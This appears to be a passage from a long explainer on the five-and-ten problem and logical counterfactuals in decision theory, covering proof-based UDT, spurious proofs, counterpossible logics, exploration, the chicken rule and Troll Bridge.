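Proof-based updateless decision theory uses this order. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has an agent choose the best policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The five-and-ten problem involves no observations, so a policy is just an action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the proof-based version as a short algorithm. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and takes the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome.

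The best outcome here is $10. Suppose the agent considers the $5 first and asks whether PA proves "if A = 5 then U = 10". PA proves "if A = 5 then U = 5" from the text of the universe program. If it also proved the first statement, it would prove that the agent does not output 5. But the agent would output 5 as soon as it learned that the first statement was provable, so PA would have proved something false. Assuming that PA proves only truths, it does not prove the first statement. The agent moves on to "if A = 10 then U = 10", which PA does prove, and takes the $10.

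If the agent considers the $10 first, it takes it immediately. PA can then prove that the agent does not take the $5, so "if A = 5 then U = 10" is provable after all. This spurious proof does no harm because the agent has already made the right choice, but it does show that Soares and Fallenstein slightly overstate their case when they say that PA can never prove that this agent avoids a particular action.

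The method works because acting on an unduly pessimistic proof can make its conclusion true. If the agent acts on a proof that taking the $10 leads to nothing, it avoids the $10, so the proved sentence is vacuously true. This doesn't work for an unduly optimistic proof. If the agent acted on a proof that taking the $5 leads to $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, which would make the proved sentence false. A sound system therefore cannot contain such a proof if the agent would act on it.

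This also rules out another failure with the same name. *5 and 10*, a wiki page on the problem, describes an agent that proves it will never take the $5, infers that taking it would bring an arbitrarily large payoff, and therefore takes it. Such an agent would have proved something false about itself. According to the page, whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it can deduce about itself.

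An earlier agent is safe for a similar reason. The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) collects every theorem of the form "if the agent does this, it gets that much", up to a maximum proof length, and then chooses the action with the largest payoff in any of them. If it proved that taking the $10 gets it nothing, it could also prove that taking the $10 gets it $10, and the two together would let it prove that taking the $10 gets it any amount at all. It would then take the $10. The agent avoids the error because it keeps searching after it finds the first proof, provided that the maximum length is large enough to include the others.

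Fallenstein notes that an agent can also avoid the problem by not comparing actions. An agent that wants at least $7 can take any action that it proves will bring at least $7. Only taking the $10 qualifies, and the agent never relies on a claim about an action that it does not take. But someone has to choose the target, and with a target of $4, the agent might take the $5.

Proof-based UDT needs a halting oracle, which no real computer has, and it can find a good action only if PA can prove what the action leads to. It can also give wrong answers about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a universe that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that the program never outputs "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. The method may therefore name "Med" as the program's best option. If an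 agent acted on such a proof about its own actions, it would make PA's result false, but this program outputs "Low" whatever the method recommends.

### Three readings of "the value of taking $10"

An agent can choose the right action without having a meaningful value for the other action. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post points out that the theorem about the chosen action comes true when the agent acts on it, but that nothing similar shows what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

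For the original agent, which takes the $5, "the value of taking $10" can mean at least three things.

The value of taking the $10 could mean the conditional expectation E[U | A = 10], the average payoff given that the agent takes the $10. The programs are deterministic and the agent outputs 5, so the probability that A = 10 is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, as it does for a drug that nobody takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as the problem an agent faces if it knows its own behavior and tries to evaluate its actions by ordinary conditioning.

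The value of taking $10 could mean the number y that makes the material conditional "if A = 10 then U = y" true. If the agent doesn't take the $10, every number does. The agent uses this reading, and the spurious proof relies on it with y = 0.

The value of taking $10 could also mean what the universe program returns if we replace the agent's output with 10. The program then becomes "if 10 = 10, return 10", so the value is $10. This is like an intervention in a causal model.

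| Reading | Value of taking $5 | Value of taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 5 | None (0/0) |
| Material conditional | 5 | Every number |
| Substitution into the universe program | 5 | 10 |

All three readings give the same value for the action the agent takes and differ only in the value they give the action it does not take. Whether any of those differing values is correct is a separate question.

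An agent that used substitution would take the $10 without having to prove anything about itself. In another comment on Slepnev's post, someone asks what proof search adds to this simpler method. Proof search lets an agent notice when another part of the universe must produce the same output as the agent.

Newcomb's problem shows why this might matter. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an extra $1,000 untouched, and it makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent. If we replace the agent's output but not the copy's, taking the extra $1,000 seems to cost nothing. Yet any agent that takes it finds the box empty, because the copy takes it too. An agent that can prove the copy's output equals its own can deduce that leaving the $1,000 leads to $1 million and taking it leads to $1,000. Benson-Tilsen gives this ability to recognize copies as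 the reason for studying agents that reason about their own output, even though simple substitution would be enough for the choice between $5 and $10.

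## Does an action that the agent's own program rules out have a value?

An action that the agent's own program rules out has a value once someone specifies what to hold fixed when the agent's output changes. Researchers disagree about whether anything makes one specification correct. For the agent that takes $5, replacing its output in the universe program gave $10 as the value of the untaken option. Two even simpler universes show how much that method depends on how the program is written.

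Suppose an agent's program outputs 5. The first universe reads the agent's output, A, and returns it. The second ignores the agent.

```
Universe 1: return A
Universe 2: return 5
```

Both universes return 5. If we replace the agent's output with 10, the first returns 10 and the second still returns 5. The program "return 10 − A" also returns 5, but returns 0 after the replacement. For any number y, the program "if A = 5, return 5; otherwise return y" returns 5 before the replacement and y after it.

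If a complete specification includes the structure of the universe program, the value of outputting 10 passes the first part of the two-part test, because it is 10 in the first universe and 5 in the second. Someone who sees only the numbers 5 and 5 can't tell which universe produced them, so for that person the value is unidentified. But if a complete specification contains only facts about what the programs return, the two universes have the same specification. Nothing in it favors 10 over 5, so the value fails the first part of the test and is ill-defined.

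There is a good case for including the structure. The line "return A" works like an equation in a causal model, which specifies how a variable would respond to changes that never occur. The two universe programs also describe different machines. If someone wired the agent to each machine and forced the signal on the wire to 10, the machines would pay different amounts.

The case against such a value starts from the fact that arithmetic determines what a fixed program outputs. Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent outputs 5, and therefore that the two universes return the same number. A compiler, which translates programs into a form that machines can run, might replace "return A" with "return 5" to save time, because A is always 5. This wouldn't change what the program does, so it would be odd if it changed the value of an action.

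A defender of structure can reply that the compiler does change something, because forcing the signal to 10 would no longer affect the payment. This seems right, but it concerns the effect of tampering with a wire, which is an ordinary causal matter because tampering is possible. Without tampering, the agent's program cannot output 10, just as 2 + 2 cannot equal 5. A claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output is a logical counterfactual. The dispute is about whether questions about logical counterfactuals have correct answers.

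### The search for a theory

Soares and Fallenstein treat a theory of logical counterfactuals as a research aim because they want to formally define the best action available to an agent. A deterministic agent will take only one action, so comparing that action with the others requires describing a world in which the agent, a deterministic part of the environment, does something it doesn't actually do. They think that world should differ in the output of the agent's algorithm, not merely in the behavior of one piece of hardware, because anything else that runs the same algorithm must give the same output.

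One way to formalize this is to extend causal graphs with logical connections. One node would represent the algorithm, and changing that node would change everything that depends on the algorithm's output. But Soares and Fallenstein could not say how to draw such a graph for an arbitrary environment, or how a change should spread through it. They ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by giving a different output, and what would happen to other logical truths, but add that it is "not clear that these questions are meaningful".

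Their program that always outputs "Low" raises the same doubt. They ask what it means to wonder what would happen if this program "chose" "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. Substitution works even for the rock: if "High" yields 3 in this universe, replacing "Low" with "High" gives 3. So an untaken option can have a value in this sense even when no one can choose it, which suggests that the puzzle about counterfactuals is separate from the question of what makes something an agent.

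Functional decision theory is a version of the same program in which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision function. Its proponents are more optimistic and regard the lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals as a technical difficulty. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture and from its negation, although one of the two is probably a contradiction. They also argue that an agent doesn't need to reason about every impossibility, only about how the things relevant to its decision depend on its output.

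The comparison with mathematicians supports only part of this. Mathematicians exploring a conjecture don't know whether it or its negation is contradictory, so both are possible as far as they know. An agent that hasn't worked out its own output is in the same position. But an agent that has already proved it will take the $5 is more like someone who knows that 7 is prime and asks what would be true if it weren't.

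In practice, functional decision theory avoids the problem by requiring a graph of the relevant dependencies as an input, which makes the value of each action well defined. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the payment, outputting 10 is worth $10. Without the arrow, it is worth $5. The theory's proponents say that deducing such graphs is perhaps its largest open problem.

### No fact of the matter

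The decision theory researcher Jessica Taylor describes a view in which we give up on finding the correct graph. A robot might learn its source code, take action X, and later run the code and find that it outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y. To respect that feeling, it might imagine a world in which the same code outputs Y, but that world would be incoherent.

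According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can work out what follows from each action that is possible as far as it knows, and choose on that basis. Once it knows its action, the conditionals about the other actions are vacuously true and therefore useless.

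This view can explain why the two universes seem different. An agent that has not yet worked out its output can quickly deduce "if A = 10, the universe returns 10" from the text of the first program and "if A = 10, the universe returns 5" from the text of the second. A nonrealist can accept that both deductions are useful for choosing without believing that they describe what would really have happened.

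Nonrealism makes it hard for people with different knowledge to judge one another's choices. The agent that turns down $10 because of a spurious proof seems to have made a mistake, since $10 was available. But an observer who has run the agent's program knows that A = 5, so for that observer every conditional about taking the $10 is vacuously true, including the one in the spurious proof. If there is no further fact about the $10, it's hard to say what the agent got wrong. Taylor regards this relativism as the main problem with nonrealism.

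In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that Taylor combines the idea that counterfactuals are subjective with the idea that an agent should evaluate an action by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows. Someone could accept the first idea and reject the second, and the spurious proof depends only on the second.

### A different program

Taylor came to prefer another view, policy-dependent source code. One program can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y, both its policy and its code would have been different. The imagined world is coherent because the robot would have looked at its code and seen program B instead of program A.

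The view implies that if the robot had acted differently, some earlier events would have been different too. Its programmers would have written program B, and something must have led them to. The advantage for the five-and-ten agent is that proving "program A outputs 5" no longer makes every claim about the $10 vacuously true, because if the agent took the $10, it would not be running program A.

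Demski objects that the most likely world in which the agent has a different program may differ greatly from the actual one. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always paid $10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this history. Perhaps such agents mostly exist in unusual worlds where going right pays $100. The agent would then go right, regardless of what going right pays in the actual world.

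Taylor replied that keeping the program fixed is even stranger, because it means imagining that a program built to maximize its payoff chooses right when left is obviously better. Taylor thought it more natural to infer that an agent that goes right is not a pure maximizer. Demski found this more plausible than the original proposal but still expected the problem to arise. If even a few of the imagined worlds were extremely rewarding, the agent might keep going right to resemble the lucky agents in them.

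A natural repair is to imagine a program identical to the real one except that it takes the other action in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one way to fill in the view, but notes that a universe could have a penalty for programs with special cases. Suppose a universe pays $10 for an output of 10 and deducts $3 if the program contains a special case. Adding a special case to the agent would bring $7, while rewriting it to prefer larger sums would bring $10. Each imagined program has a definite payoff, but "if the agent took the $10" doesn't specify which program to imagine. Similarly, the effect on health of losing ten kilograms can depend on how a person loses them.

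### Erasing what the agent knows

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) takes a position between these views. Leong argues that the question concerns our model of the world rather than the world itself, and that we can make it well defined by choosing what to forget. With complete information about a deterministic agent, only one action is consistent with the facts, so the answer to "What should it do?" is trivially the action it takes. If we forget some information about the agent, several possibilities are consistent with what remains, and we can compare them.

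In the five-and-ten problem, Leong has the agent forget everything about itself except that it follows some strategy of choosing the $5 with probability p and the $10 otherwise. The expected payoff is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p = 0. No contradiction arises, because for each value of p there could be an agent that follows that strategy. If the agent instead remembers that it maximizes its payoff, only p = 0 remains and there is nothing to compare.

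Forgetting too much can also leave an action without a single value. In a simplified version of one of Leong's examples, the first option leads to a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and the second to a choice between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten how it makes decisions can't tell what it would choose later, so neither option has a definite payoff. Leong's solution is to evaluate whole policies, which specify every choice. The best policy takes the second option and then the $10 million.

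What we choose to erase can change the value of outputting 10. If we erase the fact that A = 5 and the resulting payment but keep the text of the universe program, outputting 10 is worth 10 in the first universe and 5 in the second. If we instead erase the text and keep the fact that the universe returns 5, outputting 10 is worth 5 in both. The first choice is clearly more useful for making decisions, and that may be all Leong needs. But its usefulness is a reason to prefer one question to another, and doesn't show that the original question had an answer before we erased anything. Leong leaves open exactly when suitable erasures exist, and suggests that if there are none, there is no decision problem to solve.

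### Counterfactuals as beliefs

Demski's own proposal starts from a comparison with probability. The mathematics of probability would have been hard to invent if people had first tried to settle the correct degree of belief in every situation. They made progress by letting people's beliefs differ and requiring only that each person's beliefs be consistent. For example, the probabilities someone assigns to rain and no rain must add up to one. Demski suggests treating counterfactuals the same way, as beliefs that can vary between agents but must obey certain rules.

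The most basic rule is that a counterfactual must be right when its condition is met. If an agent believes that taking the $10 would bring $10, and it takes the $10, the belief is right only if the agent gets $10. An agent can test its belief about any action by taking that action. But the rule does not constrain beliefs about actions the agent never takes. An agent that always takes the $5 because it believes the $10 would bring nothing could go on believing this forever.

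Demski uses a Dutch book to argue for a further constraint. A Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. The argument compares two expectations about an action. The conditional expectation is what the agent expects to receive given that it takes the action. The counterfactual expectation is what the agent thinks it would receive if it took the action, and the agent uses this expectation to choose.

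Suppose an agent gives an action a 50 percent chance, with a conditional expectation of $6 and a counterfactual expectation of $8.

1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a contract for 40 cents. If the agent takes the action, the contract pays $8 minus whatever the action brings (if this is negative, the agent pays the bookmaker). If the agent does something else, the contract is void.
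2. At this point the agent is betting on the action, not choosing it, so it uses the conditional expectation. The contract is worth 0.5 × ($8 − $6) = $1, and the agent buys it.
3. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 20 cents. If the agent takes the action, it now uses the counterfactual expectation and values the contract at $8 − $8 = 0. If it does something else, the contract is void. Either way, it prefers to sell.

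The agent has lost 20 cents whatever it does, and the bookmaker didn't need to know anything the agent didn't. The agent can avoid such losses if its two expectations are equal. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a related argument against causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause. They describe a single choice in which an agent that follows the theory loses money on average, then extend it to a Dutch book.

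Between the two offers, the agent learns which action it is considering. Demski argues that this makes a change of mind reasonable only if the change depends on what the agent learns. This agent will sell the contract back whatever it learns, so it should never have bought it. The Dutch book argument also assumes that the bets don't affect anything else, including how likely the agent is to take the action. This is a common assumption in Dutch books, but it is more questionable when the agent is betting on its own behavior.

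The argument also requires the action to have a positive probability, which is a more serious limit for the present question. If the agent gave the action a chance of one in 1,000, the contract would be worth only a fifth of a cent. If the agent were certain not to take the action, the contract would be worth nothing, and the conditional expectation would be 0/0. So the argument doesn't constrain the value of the $10 for an agent that has proved it will take the $5. It does apply to an agent whose program rules out the $10 but that hasn't yet worked this out. If such an agent knows the text of the universe program, it should expect outputting 10 to yield 10 in the first universe and 5 in the second.

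Demski argues against having agents simply use conditional expectations as their counterfactuals. An agent that does so has to accept whatever it proves about its actions, which leads it to a bad decision in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. He thinks counterfactuals and conditional expectations should agree in practice, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other.

It isn't clear how to ensure that they agree. In one of Demski's examples, an agent takes one option, receives $10, and can go on believing that the other would have brought $11, because no observation ever tests that belief. A possible solution is to base counterfactuals on bets that are void when their condition is not met, so that bets on a mistaken belief about an untaken action can't keep winning. Demski has not worked out the formal theory.

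If the theory succeeds, agents can use it to form reasonable expectations, which may be all they need to make a decision. But it will not necessarily give every untaken action a single value. Two agents could follow all the rules and still disagree about an action that neither considers possible, just as two people can follow the rules of probability and disagree about the weather. The two people can eventually compare their forecasts with the actual weather, but the agents have no outcome to compare with their estimates if neither takes the action.

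### Shorter proofs

A more objective approach would get the answer from logic. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant proposed that proof length might separate real counterfactual consequences from spurious ones. He conjectured that Q is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of P if the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P then not Q". He left "much shorter" and "legitimate" undefined, since a precise definition of "legitimate" would already have solved much of the problem.

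The conjecture agrees with substitution in both universes, and no one has to decide where to substitute. In the first, "if A = 10, the universe returns 10" follows immediately from the program's text. A proof that the universe returns anything else has to establish that A is not 10, which requires working through the agent's program. In the second, the short proof gives 5.

The conjecture doesn't always give an answer. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before paying, and it is easier to prove that the agent won't output 10. That proof makes every conditional about outputting 10 vacuously true. "If A = 10, the universe pays $10" and "if A = 10, the universe does not pay $10" then have proofs of about the same length, so the conjecture supports neither.

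*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a worse failure, in which the conjecture gives a definite answer that seems wrong:

```
Universe:
  if A = 1:
    if PA is consistent, return 10
    otherwise, return 0
  otherwise, return 5

Agent:
  if PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10", output 1
  otherwise, output 2
```

The agent outputs 2 and gets 5. Since PA is consistent, it seems that the agent would have got 10 if it had output 1. But PA proves that if the agent outputs 1, it gets 0:

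1. Suppose the agent outputs 1 and does not get 0. From the text of the universe program, PA must be consistent.
2. From the text of the agent's program, the agent outputs 1 only if PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10".
3. PA can check that this proof exists, so it also proves that A = 1. It follows that PA proves U = 10.
4. PA therefore proves everything we supposed in step 1. Since PA is consistent, it remains consistent if we add that supposition as an axiom.
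5. The enlarged system has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. The supposition must therefore contradict PA.

PA does not prove that outputting 1 leads to 10, because it can't prove its own consistency. (If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would output 1 and get 0.) PA does prove that outputting 1 leads to 0, so the conjecture implies that outputting 1 would have led to 0. By the same reasoning, it implies that PA would have been inconsistent.

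If the agent checks only proofs up to some length, both conditionals have proofs, so the example can't be dismissed by claiming that one of the proofs doesn't exist. The proof of the intuitive conditional is longer than the agent's limit, and the proof of the strange one is much shorter.

PA gives a definite answer here, which counts against one possible defense of the conjecture, that counterfactuals depend on what a reasoner knows and PA cannot prove its own consistency. If that were the explanation, we would expect PA to give no answer. A better diagnosis, suggested by the counterexample's author, is that step 2 reasons backward from the agent's output to the proof search that caused it. An intervention in a causal model cuts the connection between an action and its causes, so changing the action reveals nothing about them. Logic has no accepted counterpart to this step. With substitution,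 we make the cut ourselves. If we replace A with 1 in the universe program and leave the proof search alone, the universe returns 10.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, but that version also has a counterexample. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The variant gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but it has to generalize the notion of a probability distribution to do so. Specifying how to calculate a value always makes it well defined, but does not establish that the agent should use it. The counterexample is a reason for caution about any calculation based on proof length.

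### Conditionals with impossible conditions

Philosophers have argued for longer about counterpossibles, which are counterfactual conditionals with impossible conditions. "If this program output 10, the agent would get $10" is a counterpossible, provided "this program" refers to the actual program.

On the theory of counterfactuals associated with the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a conditional is true if its conclusion holds in all the possible worlds that are most like ours among those where its condition is true. When the condition is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is vacuously true. This view is called vacuism. It implies that outputting 10 would bring the agent $10, and also nothing, and also a million dollars. The counterfactual then gives no more guidance than the material conditional did.

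Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the usual objection to vacuism with the example of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false, but vacuism makes both true. Vacuism also makes it hard to explain how mathematicians learn anything from assuming something impossible and seeing what follows, since everything would follow.

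The philosopher Timothy Williamson nevertheless defends vacuism because it keeps the logic of conditionals strong. Under vacuism, if something would be true, then whatever follows logically from it would be true as well. Critics of vacuism, including Daniel Nolan and Francesco Berto, allow impossible worlds, in which logical laws can fail. To limit these failures, Nolan proposed that every possible world is more like the actual world than any impossible world is, so impossible worlds matter only for conditionals with impossible conditions. Rohan French has also shown that every theorem of the vacuist logic can be translated into a theorem of the non-vacuist logic by adding the requirement that a conditional's condition be possible.

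The critics may well be right that some counterpossibles are false. But an agent can compare actions only if exactly one payoff y makes "if this program output 10, the agent would get y" true.

The logic that Huang and Wen propose shows why these requirements are different. It divides worlds into three layers. The first contains worlds that are possible in the ordinary sense. The second contains worlds that violate the nature of things but not logic, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50. People can reason about these worlds as usual, which is how Huang and Wen explain why gold would still be a metal. The third contains anti-logical worlds, where logical laws can fail. In these worlds, a statement and its negation can both be true, or "P" can be true while "P or Q" is false.

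For each condition, a selection function picks out the worlds to consider, and a conditional is true if its conclusion holds in all of them. In the basic system, SCP, the function can pick out no worlds, so conditionals can again be vacuously true. A stronger system, SCP1, requires the function to pick out at least one world for every condition, even a contradiction. Huang and Wen prove that both systems are decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any formula is valid.

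They count squaring the circle as a logical impossibility, so a program with an output that arithmetic rules out presumably belongs in the same category. The selection function must then choose from the anti-logical layer, where a model can assign truth values freely. SCP1 permits all of the following models:

| Anti-logical worlds selected for "this program outputs 10" | "The agent would get $10" | "The agent would get nothing" |
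|---|---|---|
| One where it gets $10 and does not get nothing | True | False |
| One where it gets nothing and does not get $10 | False | True |
| One of each | False | False |
| One where it both gets $10 and gets nothing | True | True |

No row is vacuous, because each model selects at least one world. But the number of payoffs that the agent "would get" is one in each of the first two rows, none in the third and two in the fourth, and the payoff in the first row differs from the one in the second. Nolan's condition gives no basis for choosing between the rows, because it ranks possible worlds above impossible ones but does not rank the impossible worlds among themselves.

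Huang and Wen say that the truth of a counterpossible should depend on a substantive connection between its condition and its conclusion. Their logic allows such a connection but doesn't specify one. Someone could add a rule requiring the selected worlds to differ from ours only in the agent's output and what the universe program calculates from it. Under that rule, an output of 10 would yield 10 in the first universe and 5 in the second. The rule gives these answers because it treats "return A" and "return 5" as different, but a compiler could treat them as the same without breaking any law of logic.

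## Does giving every action some probability solve both problems?

Giving every action some probability solves the problem of missing data if people can collect enough. For an agent that reasons about its own program, it replaces 0/0 with a number, but that number may be wrong or may be the answer to a different question.

The streaming service never recommended its podcast in the evening, so its log did not identify t, the share of evening users who would have played it. Suppose the service starts recommending the podcast on a random 5 percent of evening visits. The target policy's value is still 0.3 + 0.5t, because neither that policy nor the users have changed. But models with different values of t now imply different data, so the log identifies t, and the inverse-propensity estimator no longer omits the 0.5t term.

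Any positive percentage would be enough to identify t, but it may be too small to give a useful estimate. If t is 0.4, then 10,000 evening visits, each with a 5 percent chance of a recommendation, would usually put the estimate within about 4 percentage points of the truth. With a 0.1 percent chance, those visits would include only about ten recommendations, and the estimate could easily be off by 15 points.

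The estimate also assumes that a user's response to the podcast doesn't depend on how often the service recommends it. If people tire of a podcast that appears every evening, a 5 percent trial will overstate what the target policy would earn. This error may be small for a streaming service, but it can reverse the answer for an agent whose program other people can read.

### An agent that explores

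An agent can apply the same idea by exploring, which means deliberately taking each action with some small probability. Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is that probability. Suppose the agent that takes the $5 instead takes the $10 in a random 1 percent of rounds. Its conditional expectation for the $10 is then $0.10/0.01 = $10 instead of 0/0, and an agent that learns from its results will soon switch to the $10.

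This is what a designer would want, but it doesn't tell us what the $10 was worth to the original agent, because the original program never outputs 10 and the altered one sometimes does. An agent that randomizes changes the program that the question was about, whereas a service that randomizes its recommendations changes the rule that collects the data, and the question is about its users. Changing the program does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, since the payment depends only on the output.

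Exploration also has to be unpredictable to the agent. If the agent can tell that it is not about to explore, it can prove which action it will take, and the spurious proof becomes possible again. It might also treat exploration rounds as a separate situation and fail to apply what it learns in them to other rounds. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest that an agent should take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

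Another difficulty is that an agent forced to explore will eventually try everything. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of pressing it at each step has a 63 percent chance of pressing it within 1,000 steps. Demski would rather have agents explore only when the information seems worth the risk. But then they never try actions they consider too dangerous, so their beliefs about those actions stay untested. Hospitals face the same limit, since no ethical trial would leave severely ill patients untreated just to fill a gap in the records.

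### Uncertainty without exploration

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent's uncertainty about its hardware often doesn't remove the need for forced exploration. An agent that knows its program perfectly can still be unsure of the hardware it runs on, so it should never be certain what it will do. But the spurious proof can survive this uncertainty, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case. And when the uncertainty does give an untaken action a value, that value may be unreasonable.

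Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but that damage would also harm the agent in many other ways. To put numbers on this, suppose the left path pays $5, the right path pays a working agent $10, and a damaged agent loses $100. If only damage ever makes the agent go right, then E[U | right] = −$100. This expectation is defined because going right has positive probability, and more data would only confirm it, even though a working agent that went right would get $10.

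The problem is that damage affects both the path and the payoff, so exchangeability fails. A clinic would have the same problem if its only untreated severe patients were people its doctors had overlooked. Now suppose the agent also explores by flipping a coin, and let s be the share of right turns that result from damage. Then

E[U | right] = 10(1 − s) − 100s = 10 − 110s.

The agent prefers the right path only if s is below about 4.5 percent. If it explores 1 percent of the time and cosmic rays send it right one time in a million, s is about 0.01 percent and the expectation is $9.99. Exploration works here, as randomization does in a trial, because the coin is independent of the damage. Without the coin, the agent avoids the right path because only damaged agents take it, which remains true as long as it avoids the path.

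### One theft and a habit of theft

Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, but taking the same action routinely may have different results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and can judge this well, perhaps by reading the agent's program. If every agent explores, the interviewer may not mind a tiny chance of theft.

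Suppose the job pays $100, a theft brings another $50, and the interviewer turns away any agent whose program usually steals.

| How often the program would steal | Payoff when it chooses to steal | Payoff when it chooses not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the time | $150 | $100 |
| 99 percent of the time | $0 | $0 |

An agent that explores will learn from the first row that stealing brings $50 more. If it then makes stealing its normal behavior, nobody hires it.

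The coin that triggers a theft is unrelated to anything else that affects the payoff, so this is not confounding. But the payoff depends on the whole policy as well as the action, so "the value of stealing" is not a single number until someone specifies the policy. Similarly, the effect of a total cholesterol of 220 depends on which kind of cholesterol makes up the total. Off-policy evaluation avoids this problem by assuming that an action has one expected reward in each context, whatever the policy. Here it is better to ask what each program would earn, which a designer could measure by sending different programs to different interviews.

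### The chicken rule

An agent can get some of the benefits of exploration without ever exploring. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a 2011 post that develops an idea of Slepnev's and Vladimir Nesov's, has the agent "play chicken with the universe": if it can prove that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has an oracle that determines what PA can prove, and it follows three steps:

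1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose PA proved "if A = 10 then U = 0". PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the text of the universe program, so it would prove that A is not 10. By the chicken rule, the agent would then output 10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, it cannot prove "if A = 10 then U = 0". Exactly one payoff provably follows from each action, and the agent takes the $10. Having the chicken rule in the agent's program is enough to block the spurious proof, so the agent never has to apply it.

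This gives the untaken $5 a single value, but only relative to what PA can prove. Anyone who also assumes that PA proves only truths can work out that the agent takes the $10, so for them every payoff again follows from taking the $5. The method also fails if PA cannot prove any payoff for one of the actions.

The post applies the rule to Newcomb's problem, where the agent leaves the extra $1,000 and finds $1 million in the closed box. One reader suggested replacing the rule with a very small probability that the agent acts at random. A reply in the comments points out that all copies of the agent would then have to make correlated random choices, which is unrealistic in some problems. The choices would not be correlated if, for example, the agent and the predictor's copy each independently departed from their usual choice 1 percent of the time.

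| Usual choice | Average payoff when the agent leaves the $1,000 | Average payoff when the agent takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

In both rows, taking the $1,000 looks better by exactly $1,000. An agent that learns from this comparison will end up in the first row, earning about $11,000, although the program in the second row earns about $990,000. As with the security guard, the agent's occasional departures from its usual action do not show what a different policy would earn.

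### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule also creates a new problem. *Troll Bridge* illustrates it with a story based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10.

In the purely logical version, the bridge explodes if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent does not cross, by an argument close to the one in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. This is understandable, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong.

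A second version is harder to excuse because the agent can weigh risks. It gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves, and it decides as follows:

- If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses.
- If it gives staying probability zero, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal.

The first two clauses are a form of the chicken rule, and they ensure that the agent never has to use 0/0 as an expectation. If the agent crosses because of the first clause, the troll blows up the bridge.

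Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent is certain of C, so it cannot have crossed because it expected to gain more than the 0 it would get by staying.
3. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if C is provable, it is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

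The agent is now certain that crossing would bring −10, so it stays. Crossing still has a positive probability, because the agent cannot rule out that its own logic is inconsistent. The conditional expectation is therefore defined, but it seems wrong. If the agent crossed because it expected the bridge to hold, the troll would leave the bridge alone.

The size of the loss makes no difference. If an explosion lost the agent only a millionth of a point, the agent would still give up the chance to gain 10 points, because it is certain of the explosion.

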